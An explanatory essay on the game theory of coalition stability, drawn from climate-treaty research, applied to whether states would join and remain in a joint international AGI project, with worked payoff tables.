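# Coalition stability and climate clubs: who would join a joint AGI project, and who would stay

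## What is a joint AGI project, and when is a coalition of states stable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In a joint AGI project, several states together fund and govern the development of AGI and share its benefits. Whether such a project could last depends on which states would join and which would stay when tempted to leave. Economists have studied this kind of question since about 1990, mostly for pollution treaties. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and most of the terms needed here come from their models.

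Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts can. The more capable the system must be, the fewer states could hope to build it alone.

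A universal project is a joint AGI project that includes every state able to build AGI and is open to all others. It would combine the leading powers' work and leave no serious competitor outside. A club is a coalition that reserves benefits for its members or penalises outsiders. An AGI club would build AGI for its members and decide what everyone else gets and on what terms.

As of December 2026, no joint AGI project appears to exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists several proposals, including a Multinational AGI Consortium and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Many people also want a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what it would be for. The closest existing project is the European Future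 AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in kind, and the seven governments are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running day and night. The laboratory plans to study models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation, but AGI is not its declared aim.

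### Agreements without an enforcer

Taking part in any such project is voluntary, because no authority stands above states. Unlike firms that sign a contract, governments mostly can't take each other to court. Finus (2004) points out in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* that the International Court of Justice can open a case only if the accused state agrees. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) describes this freedom to take part in treaties or not as the essence of sovereignty.

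States can also leave a coalition after joining. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty in which 38 industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, cite that withdrawal as a reason to treat every agreement as provisional. The United States has been blunt about its freedom of action on AI. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2025, Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* quoted the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

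An agreement that survives in these conditions has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. This doesn't require goodwill, since a government may stay in a treaty it dislikes because it would lose a market by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the idea to environmental treaties and concluded that they can achieve little.

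### What insiders and outsiders get

A state has less reason to join a coalition if it will get the benefits anyway, as it will when the coalition produces a public good. No one can keep others from enjoying a public good, and one user's enjoyment does not reduce it for the rest. A stable climate is the usual example, and a lower risk of AI accidents that cause damage across borders would be another. Other benefits are excludable, meaning that the provider can withhold them from those who do not join or pay. Members of a climate research pact can keep their clean-energy designs to themselves, and the owner of an AI model can cut off a user's access. Scholefield and colleagues note that computing power is also excludable, because it comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain.

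Free riding means benefiting from what a coalition provides without contributing to it. A country outside a climate treaty saves the cost of cutting its emissions but still gets the milder climate. A state that funds no AI safety research can still read what others publish.

Free riding is only possible if the coalition benefits outsiders. Economists call effects on outsiders, whether helpful or harmful, spillovers (or externalities). Emission cuts help outsiders, and so would a published method for keeping AI systems under human control. A climate coalition's tariff on outsiders' exports hurts them, and so would a military lead that AGI gave its owners. *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022) makes a similar distinction between emission cuts, which benefit outsiders, and trade agreements, which leave them worse off. Outsiders hope the coalition will grow without them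 when spillovers are helpful, but have reason to fear its growth when spillovers are harmful. A joint AGI project would probably produce both kinds, so it would be a mistake to assume that all results about climate treaties apply to it.

A state's outside option is what it can expect if it stays out of the coalition or leaves it. A country outside a climate treaty often has a fairly comfortable one, because it can keep burning oil, and at a lower price now that the members are buying less. A state outside an AGI project might build its own system, rent access to someone else's, or get neither. At worst, Forethought warns, it would risk total disempowerment. These options depend on who else is in the coalition and what the members decide to do.

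### The two-stage game

Most of the theory rests on one simple game. First, all states decide at the same time whether to join. Then the members choose what gives them the highest total payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. In climate models, states choose how far to cut emissions. In a joint AGI project, members would choose how much money and computing power to contribute, how fast to go, and what to share.

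A state deciding whether to join has to work backwards. It predicts how members and outsiders would act if it joined and how they would act if it stayed out, then chooses the outcome it prefers.

*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) sets out the many simplifications in the standard version. There is a single coalition, which any state may join, and each state decides only once whether to join. No money changes hands, each government acts as a single decision-maker for its population, and everybody knows the costs and benefits. Members comply with whatever the coalition decides. Finus calls what such models assume about members' willingness to cooperate with each other "heroic". For AGI, the assumption of known payoffs looks at least as heroic, since governments disagree about whether the technology is an ordinary industrial prize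 or something far larger.

### Internal and external stability

The usual test of whether a coalition is stable comes from the theory of price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry in which some firms jointly restrict their output to raise the price. The remaining firms sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders therefore always earn more than members, so it is not obvious why any firm would remain a member.

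The answer is that a firm which leaves does not get what outsiders earn today. Its departure shrinks the cartel, the price falls, and the firm becomes an outsider in a poorer market. The right comparison is between a member's payoff now and an outsider's payoff *after* the departure. Write V_in(k) for the payoff of each member when the coalition has k members, and V_out(k) for the payoff of each outsider. Then:

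- internal stability (no member would gain by leaving): V_in(k) ≥ V_out(k − 1)
- external stability (no outsider would gain by joining): V_out(k) ≥ V_in(k + 1)

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The full coalition, which contains every state in the model, automatically meets the second condition because no outsiders remain. When states differ from one another, stability depends on which states are members as well as how many, so each state has to compare its payoff with and without itself in that particular group.

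d'Aspremont and colleagues give an example that shows how this works. There are n identical firms, buyers demand n(1 − p) units at price p, and it costs a firm q²/2 to produce q units. The only stable cartel has three members, however large the industry, so long as it contains at least four firms. With ten firms, those curves give the following profits per firm, in thousandths of a unit of money:

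| Firms in the cartel | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125.0 |
| 2 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 127.9 | 130.8 |
| 4 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
| 9 | 156.7 | 196.5 |
| 10 | 166.7 | – |

A member of the three-firm cartel earns 127.9 and would earn 127.5 if it left, so it stays. An outsider earns 130.8 and would earn 130.2 as the fourth member, so it stays out. A cartel of all ten firms would raise each firm's profit from 125 with no cartel to 166.7, but any single firm could then earn 196.5 by leaving.

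The same paper proves that at least one stable cartel always exists when the firms are identical and finite in number. The proof starts with one firm and adds others one at a time for as long as the next entrant gains by joining. Because the number of firms is finite, the process must end, at a size where no outsider gains by joining and no member gains by leaving. With a continuum of infinitely small firms, no cartel is stable, because a single firm's exit doesn't change the price and so every member gains by leaving.

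The damage that an exit does also matters for coalitions of states. When outsiders do better than members, a member stays only if its departure would reduce what the coalition provides by enough to leave that member worse off. In a joint AGI project, the states with the most chips and researchers would do the most damage by leaving, but they also have the best prospects on their own.

### Who may enter

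The external test above assumes open membership, under which any state that wants to join can do so. Under a consent rule, a majority of the members, or all of them, must approve a newcomer. A coalition with such a rule can be externally stable even when outsiders want to join, because the members turn them away. There are also rules in between, and *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2003) compares six rules.

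Turning away applicants can help a coalition, even one that aims to get more countries to contribute. Finus shows why, using STACO, a climate model that divides the world into twelve regions. Without payments between members, cooperation benefits some regions much more than others. China can cut emissions cheaply, so an efficient coalition assigns it a large share of the cuts, but it gains little from the result. The European Union is in the opposite position. If a region that benefits from the others' cuts joins a coalition and makes the existing members worse off, they leave and the coalition collapses. Members can prevent this by vetoing the region's entry.

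In the STACO model, no coalition of two or more regions is stable under open membership. One is stable if a majority of members must approve entry, and three are stable if all members must approve, including a coalition of China and the energy exporters. The best of these three raises the world's total gain over a century only modestly, from $1,960 billion to $2,190 billion, compared with $6,031 billion if all twelve regions cooperated. Finus advises readers to draw only qualitative conclusions from such numbers. He concludes that open membership, which almost every environmental treaty has, should not be taken for granted. NATO, the European Union and the World Trade Organization all admit new members by vote.

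An AGI club would very likely restrict its membership too, if only to protect its secrets. A universal project is open to all states by definition, so it would have to remain stable without restricting membership.

### Joining, complying and making a difference

People often speak of a treaty's "success" as if it were one thing, when it can succeed or fail in three separate ways.

A coalition needs states to join. The Framework Convention on Climate Change, which imposed no specific cuts, had 186 parties when Finus wrote. Only 38 countries had accepted limits under Kyoto, and the United States then withdrew.

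Members also have to comply. Karp and Sakamoto note that members of environmental agreements usually keep to them even without explicit sanctions, but Finus cites more than 300 breaches a year of the convention on trade in endangered species. In a joint AGI project, states would join by signing the treaty and comply by, for instance, not training a rival system in secret.

Barrett argues that getting states to join a treaty is harder than getting them to comply with it. International norms press states to honour the treaties they have signed, but don't oblige them to sign. Also, the worst a cheating member can do to the others is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving is strong enough to stop them from cheating. This seems right when the other members can detect a breach and still respond to it. It is less obviously right for a hidden training run,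 which might leave them unable to punish the state that cheated.

Finally, the coalition has to change what its members do. The few studies Finus found on the effects of pollution treaties suggest that members cut emissions by about as much as they would have out of self-interest anyway. This includes the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which nearly every country has joined. An AGI treaty could have as little effect. If every capable state pooled a tenth of its computing power and used the rest to race the others, participation and compliance could both be perfect and the race would continue much as before.

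## Why do voluntary agreements stay small when the gains are large?

In the cartel example, three of the ten firms stayed together and the other seven did better outside. Economists applied the same stability test to pollution treaties in the early 1990s and found that a coalition with large benefits usually kept only a few members. Large coalitions held mainly when cooperation added little to what countries would have done anyway. This pattern is called the small-coalition paradox, and it is a strong theoretical reason to doubt that a universal AGI project would last.

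Two papers did much to establish that voluntary agreements stay small. The first is Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993), reprinted in *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from the Italian research foundation FEEM. In their model, each country benefits from its own emissions and suffers from everyone's. The countries are identical and play the standard two-stage game. A coalition has to be profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would with no agreement, and it has to pass the internal and external stability tests. Carraro and Siniscalco conclude that such coalitions exist but generally have few members, however many countries are negotiating.

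Carraro and Siniscalco argue that the decision to join a coalition is closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The last country needed for a stable coalition would prefer another country to join instead, but it will join if no other country does. The danger is that they all wait for one another. This is still more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, which earlier writers often used to describe shared pollution, because in that game each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

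Barrett's 1994 paper used two models, and both supported his pessimism about treaties among many countries. In one, a single calculation determines how many countries sign, what the treaty requires and how outsiders behave. In the other, countries face each other repeatedly and can punish cheats, but only with punishments they would still be willing to carry out when the time came.

### The standard case

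The best-known version of the result can be derived with a little algebra. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) set it out soon after the 1992 Rio summit, drawing on a working paper by Barrett.

The model has n identical countries. Each chooses an effort q, which could be tonnes of emissions cut or, in the AI case, work on preventing accidents that cross borders. This costs the country cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Each unit of effort, whoever makes it, gives every country a benefit of b. If total effort is Q, a country's payoff is bQ − cq²/2.

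An outsider counts only its own benefit. It keeps adding effort until the cost of one more unit, cq, equals b, so it chooses b/c. Members of a coalition of k countries count the benefit to all k of them, so each chooses kb/c. Total effort is then (b/c)(k² + n − k). After subtracting each country's costs, the payoffs in units of b²/c are:

- member: V_in(k) = k²/2 − k + n
- outsider: V_out(k) = k² − k + n − 1/2

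With ten countries, that gives:

| Countries in the coalition | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

If all ten countries cooperated, each would get a payoff of 50, more than five times what it would get without an agreement. But a country that left while the other nine kept cooperating would get 81.5.

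Putting the two payoff formulas into the internal stability test and collecting terms gives

(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0,

which rules out any coalition of more than three. The external test holds for any coalition of at least two. So coalitions of two and three are both stable. In fact, a third country gets 11.5 whether it joins or not, and FAO breaks the tie by assuming that it joins.

The condition does not depend on the number of countries, n, so at most three cooperate whether there are ten countries or two hundred. With ten, the coalition of three raises the world's total from 95 to 143, a gain of 48 out of a possible 405, or about 12%.

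That share falls quickly as the number of countries, n, rises. It equals 12(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)²), which is 100% for three countries, 45% for five and 3% for twenty. This matters for AGI because only a few states might be able to build it. If there were three such states and they were alike, all three could cooperate under the model. Each further state that caught up would make it harder to capture most of the gain.

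### What a leaver saves and what it loses

The limit of three is easier to understand if we follow one country as it leaves the full coalition of ten. We measure effort in units of b/c.

The leaver cuts its effort from 10 to 1, which saves it 49.5. Each of the other nine now has one fewer partner's benefits to consider, so it cuts its effort from 10 to 9. Total effort falls from 100 to 82, so the leaver loses 18 in benefits but still gains 31.5 overall.

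In general, a country that leaves a coalition of k saves (k² − 1)/2 and loses 2(k − 1). The saving grows roughly with the square of k, while the loss grows only linearly. The two are equal at k = 3.

The remaining nine members' cut in effort from 10 to 9 is the only punishment in the model, and it is mild. It is credible because the nine are doing what is now best for them as a group. A harsher response would hurt them too, so the leaver has no reason to expect one. According to FAO, one departure among many generally does the remaining members little harm, so they have reason to respond only a little. If the treaty fixed each member's effort in advance, the others wouldn't respond at all, the leaver would lose only k − 1, and no coalition of any size would hold.

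Leaving is also attractive because the leaver still benefits from all 82 units of effort. The remaining nine can't exclude it from a stable climate. If they could, it would be left with the 0.5 that its own effort is worth to it, and leaving would make it much worse off.

The size of the coalition doesn't depend on b or c. Doubling b makes cooperation worth four times as much, but it also makes leaving worth four times as much. Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation* that each parameter scales the gains and losses from taking part by the same factor, so it cancels out. For AI, this means that convincing governments that accidents would be twice as damaging might lead them to put in more effort, but wouldn't by itself bring more of them into the coalition.

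### Other costs and benefits give other numbers

The number three comes from the shape of the cost and benefit curves, and Okada gives a simpler case in which it changes. Each country chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Each unit of effort costs that country c and gives every country b. A coalition acts only if it has more than c/b members, because otherwise its members' costs exceed their benefits. The stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition. If any member leaves, the rest stop, so every member knows that the others will act only if it stays.

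Suppose there are ten countries and b is 1. If c is 2.5, three countries cooperate, although each country would gain 7.5 if all ten did. If c is 9.5, all ten cooperate, but each gains only 0.5. The large coalition is stable because this gain is so small that if any member left, the rest would no longer benefit from cooperating.

FAO compares four other combinations from Barrett's working paper. Together with Okada's case they give:

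| Benefit of one more unit of effort | Cost of one more unit | Size of the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|
| constant | rises steadily | 3 (2 if there are only two countries) |
| constant | rises without limit near a maximum effort | 2 |
| falls | rises steadily | anywhere from none to all |
| falls | constant | none |
| constant | constant, up to a maximum effort | smallest whole number above c/b (Okada) |

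The third row allows a coalition of everyone, but FAO reports that when there are many countries, most of them sign only if full cooperation would barely improve on no cooperation. The size of the coalition is therefore sensitive to the assumptions, but the conclusion that large coalitions and large gains rarely occur together is much less sensitive to them.

Coalitions do so badly in the fourth row because outsiders undo their work. Every outsider wants the same total effort, so when the coalition does one unit more, the outsiders do one unit less. Carraro and Siniscalco considered this reaction crucial to whether cooperation can work, but doubted that it was serious for carbon dioxide, since they could hardly think of a country that would emit more because others emitted less. It could be more serious for AI. If a coalition slowed its development to be careful, its rivals might well speed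 up to overtake it.

More recent and detailed models show the same tension. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated unequal regions over time in *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, using figures from an established climate-economy model. Even when a large coalition formed at the start, it shrank as the planet warmed. Warming raised the gains from free riding faster than it raised the value of full cooperation. A sudden climate disaster briefly brought some regions back into the coalition.

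### Which assumptions matter?

FAO points out that differences between countries make it easier to see who would join, because some have more to gain than others, while identical countries would each rather stay out. But these differences do not obviously solve the underlying problem. *Self-enforcing climate coalitions for farsighted countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) cites work by Pavlova and De Zeeuw in which unequal countries can sustain large coalitions, but again only when there is little to gain. The paper calls the paradox "remarkably robust" under the usual stability test.

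They are more critical of the assumption that only one coalition can form, calling it needlessly restrictive. The ten-country example lends this criticism some support. Suppose nine of the ten countries formed three separate coalitions of three. No country would gain by leaving its coalition or moving to another, and the tenth would still prefer to stay out. The world's total would rise to 239, which captures 36% of the possible gain instead of 12%. This works because each group's effort helps everyone and leaves the other groups' incentives unchanged. Those conditions would not hold as well for three AGI projects racing each other.

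The standard model also has no penalties or payments. To hold all ten countries together, a penalty would have to reduce a departing country's payoff by at least 31.5, nearly two-thirds of what it gets as a member, and the others would have to be willing to impose it. Carraro and Siniscalco prove that members of a stable coalition cannot enlarge it by paying others to join unless some countries commit to staying, because the original members already had an incentive to leave the larger coalition and paying the newcomer strengthens that incentive.

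The assumption that countries decide only once is perhaps the hardest to defend. Suppose the ten countries play the game every year, and all of them stop cooperating permanently if one cheats. A country that cheated would get 90.5 in the first year, before the others could react, and 9.5 in every later year. If it kept the agreement, it would get 50 every year. FAO shows that no country gains by cheating as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, and that this holds for any number of countries.

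Repetition doesn't fully solve the problem, because the threat of punishment is hard to believe. After a breach, the nine countries that had done nothing wrong would also be stuck at 9.5 when they could all have 50 again. They would be very tempted to forgive and start over, and a potential cheat would know it. Barrett's second model therefore allows only punishments that survive renegotiation.

With that restriction, the number of countries matters again. In one of FAO's examples, extra effort brings diminishing benefits and each unit has a constant cost. At most 67 countries can sustain full cooperation if the cost is 0.99, and at most 102 can if it is 0.65. But countries also do more without a treaty when the cost is lower. A hundred countries acting separately would make a total effort of 1 at a cost of 0.99 and 35 at a cost of 0.65, while the best total is about 99 in both cases. The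 gain from cooperating is less than half as large at the lower cost, where more countries can cooperate.

Carraro and Siniscalco left repetition out for a more practical reason. They knew of no environmental negotiation in which countries had threatened to pollute more as a punishment. Much of the spending on emission cuts is irreversible. The extra pollution would also harm the punisher and could not be aimed at the cheat alone. This objection is specific to pollution, so repetition may support more cooperation where states can punish selectively.

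Harstad finds that time can also help through the length of the agreement. In his model, members of a short agreement invest too little in green technology, because a country that has already invested can expect tougher terms at the next negotiation. If a country refuses to join, the others may sign a short agreement, hoping it will join the next one. The resulting low investment hurts the absent country too, so staying out becomes less attractive and the coalition can have more than three members.

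Whether a member leaves also depends on what it expects the others to do. The standard model assumes that the other nine keep cooperating, which gives the leaver 81.5. If they would all stop cooperating instead, the leaver would get only 9.5 and would do better to stay and collect 50. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens 1997) describes a long-running split between economists who expect only small coalitions to be stable and those who think a coalition of all countries can be. Models in which states anticipate further departures can produce coalitions much larger than three.

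### Signatures and effort

Actual treaties appear at first to contradict the theory's prediction that only three countries will cooperate. Zhu and colleagues count 194 signatory states to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, and about 150 countries signed each of the two 1992 Rio conventions, on climate and on biological diversity.

However, the paradox concerns agreements that require much more than countries would do alone, and these treaties require much less than full cooperation would. Under the Paris Agreement, each country pledges its own contribution, and critics have long complained that the combined pledges are too weak to meet its temperature goals. Harstad contrasts this broad but shallow design with the narrower but deeper Kyoto Protocol.

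The Convention on Biological Diversity is an even clearer case. Its members agreed that rich countries would pay poor ones for the extra cost of conservation, but left the amounts for later meetings. When FAO was writing, countries had signed up to principles and a procedure. FAO observes that the near-universal membership could equally mean that the convention had achieved nearly full cooperation or that it had merely written down what countries would have done anyway.

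FAO's model of conservation funding suggests which reading is more likely. If conservation is very cheap relative to its value to the donors, as many as 71 donor countries could sustain full cooperation. But then twenty donors acting separately would pay for 99.8% of the ideal amount, so a treaty would add little. When conservation is more expensive, the twenty would pay for only about 37% of the ideal amount. A treaty would then be very valuable, but at most three countries could sustain one.

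Broad, shallow treaties can still be worthwhile. Harstad, citing Finus and Maus, notes that "modesty may pay" because a less demanding agreement attracts more members. In the ten-country example, suppose that members always agree to do only a third of what would be best for them as a group. A member of the full coalition then gets 27.8 and would get 27.5 by leaving, so all ten stay. Together they capture 45% of the possible gain, compared with 12% for the ambitious coalition of three. A universal AI agreement that required only modest safety work could similarly do more good than a demanding one among a few states.

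The number of signatories, whether large or small, is therefore a poor indicator of a treaty's effect. FAO admits that nobody can observe what the members would have done without the treaty, and that any difference it made may be too small to detect.

Members also can't necessarily start with a modest treaty and tighten it later. If the ten countries raised their ambition from a third of the ideal effort to a half, each would get 37.5 by staying and 41 by leaving, so the full coalition would break up. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) similarly argues that, although Kyoto's emission limits were too generous, a new treaty with stricter limits would be more effective only if it also enforced participation and compliance.

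## Do larger coalitions hold when states look further ahead?

In the standard stability test, a state considering leaving assumes that the other members would stay, even if its departure would give some of them a reason to leave too. Vosooghi and colleagues call such states myopic and attribute the small coalitions that the test predicts to this assumption. A state that foresaw the others' reactions might decide to stay.

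In the ten-country example, a country gets 50 if it stays in the full coalition. A country that leaves gets 81.5 if the other nine carry on, or 9.5 if all cooperation ends. If other countries also leave until the remaining members prefer to stay, the first to leave gets 65.5, which is more than 50, so the full coalition still breaks up.

### When one departure leads to others

A coalition is farsightedly stable if no member would gain by leaving, given the whole chain of reactions that would follow. Chwe (1994) was among the first to develop the idea for coalitions in general. Harstad illustrates it with a version in which members leave one at a time and can't come back.

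The calculation starts with the smallest coalitions and works upwards. Three countries stay together, as before. Four do not, because a member that left would be outside a stable coalition of three and would get 15.5 instead of 14. If one member leaves a coalition of five, the remaining four won't stay together, so a second member leaves as well. The first to leave would then be outside a coalition of three and get 15.5, which is less than the 17.5 it had as a member, so all five stay.

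Repeating this for every size up to ten gives:

| Size of the coalition | Payoff of a member | Size at which departures stop | Payoff of the leaver | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | no coalition | 9.5 | yes |
| 3 | 11.5 | 2 | 11.5 | yes (tie) |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 15.5 | no |
| 5 | 17.5 | 3 | 15.5 | yes |
| 6 | 22 | 5 | 29.5 | no |
| 7 | 27.5 | 5 | 29.5 | no |
| 8 | 34 | 5 | 29.5 | yes |
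| 9 | 41.5 | 8 | 65.5 | no |
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 65.5 | no |

A country that leaves the full coalition expects one more to follow, because a coalition of nine is not stable. It then benefits from the efforts of the remaining eight. Foresight makes leaving less attractive, but the country's payoff is still higher if it leaves (65.5) than if it stays (50).

A coalition of eight nevertheless raises the world's total to 403, which captures 76% of the possible gain, compared with 12% for a coalition of three. But each of the two outsiders gets 65.5 while each member gets 34, so every country would prefer to be one of the outsiders, and the model doesn't predict which two will be.

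### When leavers form their own coalition

*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) lets countries outside a coalition cooperate with one another. In its game, one country proposes a coalition, which forms if everyone invited agrees. Its members are then bound to each other, and nobody can join or leave. The remaining countries repeat the process until every country is either in a coalition or on its own. Each proposer predicts what the countries it leaves out will do.

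With four countries, one that stands alone can expect the other three to cooperate. It gets 9.5, compared with 8 if all four cooperated, so the full coalition doesn't form. With five, a country that stood alone would leave four behind, and those four would split into one and three. The first country would get 10.5, compared with 12.5 in the full coalition, so all five cooperate. For up to 20 countries, the full coalition forms only when there are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20.

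Ten countries split into a pair and a group of eight. Each member of the pair gets 66, more than the 65.5 it would get alone, and each of the eight gets 36. Together the two groups capture 80% of the possible gain.

Harstad gives the same stable sizes, up to 20, for his simpler version. The payoff formulas match these sizes up to eight, but if leavers always remain single, the formulas give 12 as the next stable size, not 13.

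Some of Ray and Vohra's results don't depend on these payoffs. When the full coalition fails, the largest coalition still includes more than half of all countries, and no two coalitions have the same size. A hundred countries form at most seven coalitions. These results cast doubt on the three coalitions of three that seemed stable when countries looked one step ahead. Their members would get 23.5 each, while all ten countries together could get 50 each, so some country would propose the full coalition instead.

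The result depends heavily on the rule that a coalition can't change once it has formed. The ten countries produce a total of 420 when they split into a pair and a group of eight, and 500 when they all cooperate, so the eight could afford to pay the pair to join them. But if countries expected such payments, all ten would want to be in the pair, and the payments can't go to everyone. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that the rule matters and say it is unclear how to do without it.

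Vosooghi and colleagues do allow renegotiation, and they find that their coalitions survive it. They model economic growth and climate change with farsighted countries that can differ in capital, productivity and fuel reserves. In the version they can solve exactly, which has very patient governments and fewer than 78 countries, the size of each coalition is a Tribonacci number: 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24 or 44. From 7 onwards, each number is the sum of the three before it. A coalition of four countries can therefore hold but one of five can't, which is the reverse of what Ray and Vohra found.

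Osmani and Tol (2009) and Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018) also assume farsighted countries when modelling climate treaties. De Zeeuw (2008) found that the stable number of members changes with the cost of adjusting emissions relative to climate damage, so it would be unwise to conclude that a joint AGI project needs five members or must avoid having four. The more dependable result is that foresight can sustain much larger coalitions, often alongside other coalitions. Harstad reports a similar finding by Asheim and colleagues (2006), in whose model two agreements can leave every country better off than a single global treaty would.

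Members may also leave as a group. If three members of the coalition of eight left to form their own coalition, they would get 31.5 each instead of 34, so they do better by staying. Technology agreements may be more vulnerable to group exits. In *Leading the Way*, Nax and Norman (2011) consider a global pact to share renewable energy technology. No single country may want to leave it, but a group of technologically advanced countries might prefer to share only among themselves. Nax and Norman recommend starting with small clubs of similar countries. Their progress raises the value of later collaboration, so larger coalitions that would have failed at first can hold.

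### Is the threat to dissolve believable?

A full coalition is much easier to sustain if any departure would end cooperation. Chander and Tulkens (1997) built this expectation into the concept of the core. An agreement is in the core if no group of countries could do better by leaving together. That depends on what the remaining countries would do, and the paper assumed they would each act alone.

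Under that assumption, no group of countries would gain by leaving the full coalition of ten. A country that leaves alone gets 9.5. Larger groups do better, but even nine countries leaving together would get only 41.5 each, less than the 50 they each have already. An older version of the core makes the harsher assumption that the countries left behind stop contributing altogether, so a country leaving alone would get only 0.5. Ray and Vohra reject that assumption as "clearly not credible", because countries acting alone would still make some effort for their own benefit.

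The milder threat is also hard to believe. Once one country has left, the other nine get 41.5 each if they stay together and 9.5 each if they split up, so each would lose 32 by carrying out the threat. They could write into the treaty that it lapses when anyone leaves, but nothing would stop them from signing a new one the next day.

The threat to stop cooperating if a member leaves is believable when the remaining members would rather stop, as in Okada's example of ten countries that gain only 0.5 each from cooperating. If cooperation among the remaining nine is still very valuable, the leaver can expect them to continue.

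Karp and Sakamoto study a less drastic kind of collapse. In each period, any country can dissolve the existing coalition and reopen negotiations. The countries share a belief about how likely each outcome is. Small agreements don't last, because their members would rather try again and perhaps end up as outsiders next time. A large agreement can last if its members have what Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism", the belief that another large agreement is possible but far from certain. If they were sure of replacing it quickly, they would break it up in the hope of being outside the next one, and if they had no hope of a better agreement, they would settle for a mediocre one. If countries are patient, a large agreement can emerge after a series of failures.

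### A short agreement as a threat

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found a threat that the remaining members might want to carry out. Members choose how long the treaty will last after they see who has joined. If a country that everyone expected to join stays out, the others sign a one-period treaty while they wait for it to return. They invest too little in green technology during that period, which harms the absent country too. The threat works because a treaty can limit emissions but not investment, which is harder to define and verify.

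Under a long treaty, tight emission limits encourage members to invest, because a country with more wind farms can meet its limit more cheaply. This incentive fades just before the next negotiation, when a country that has invested can expect tougher terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the last period of a treaty, each member invests only as much as it would with no treaty, so a treaty that lasts one period does not increase investment.

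For the threat to support a large coalition, the members must be willing to wait for one missing country, and each member must prefer joining to missing a period. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, a set of lecture notes, derives both conditions. Write m for the number of members and δ for the value of next period's payoff relative to this period's. Let x measure how costly green technology is compared with using less energy. Then a coalition of more than three holds if:

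- the others would wait: m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((x + δ)/(x + 1)))
- no member would stay out: x(m − 3) ≤ δ(m − 1)

The left side of the second condition reflects what a country saves by using more energy for one period, and the right side reflects what it loses because everyone invests less.

For ten countries, x must lie between (64 − 81δ)/17 and 9δ/7, or between 0.43 and 0.9 if δ is 0.7. If x is below that range, technology matters so much that the others won't sacrifice a period of investment to wait for one country. If x is above it, the lost investment matters too little to deter anyone from staying out. If δ is below 0.62, no value of x works.

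Coalitions are again limited to three countries if the treaty can also regulate investment or if its length is fixed in advance. A large coalition also forms only if countries expect one, because a coalition of two or three remains possible. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second kind of green technology that countries can install quickly. Members don't underinvest in it before a negotiation, so if it is cheap enough, the threat becomes too weak to hold a large coalition together.

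Delay alone might also be enough to deter states from leaving. According to Karp and Sakamoto, Kovac and Schmidt obtain large agreements without the hold-up problem when a departure causes a costly delay in reaching a long-term agreement.

### Changing conditions and repeated renegotiation

A country can plan for the distant future without anticipating how other countries will respond if it joins or leaves a coalition. The regions in Zhu and colleagues' model plan over an unlimited future and take into account that warming above a threshold makes a climate disaster more likely. But their coalition only has to pass the ordinary internal and external stability tests at each point in time. The possibility of a disaster makes the stable coalition smaller than in simulations that ignore it, so awareness of a shared danger doesn't necessarily make states cooperate more.

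Zhu and colleagues also let members share technology, which raises what they earn from production, and does so more when the coalition represents a larger share of the world economy. In a simplified version with identical regions, sharing attracts members as well as sanctions of the same strength do. The detailed simulations follow several regions separately, unlike Nordhaus's dynamic club model. In these simulations, sharing always supports larger coalitions than sanctions do.

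In the ten-country example, a much smaller member-only benefit can hold the full coalition together if countries foresee further departures. If each member receives the same extra benefit whatever the coalition's size, that benefit has to be 31.5 when countries look only one step ahead, but 5 is enough when they look further. With a benefit of 5, seven countries would stay together but eight or nine would not, so if one country left the full coalition, two more would follow. The first to leave would end up with 51.5, compared with 55 if it stayed.

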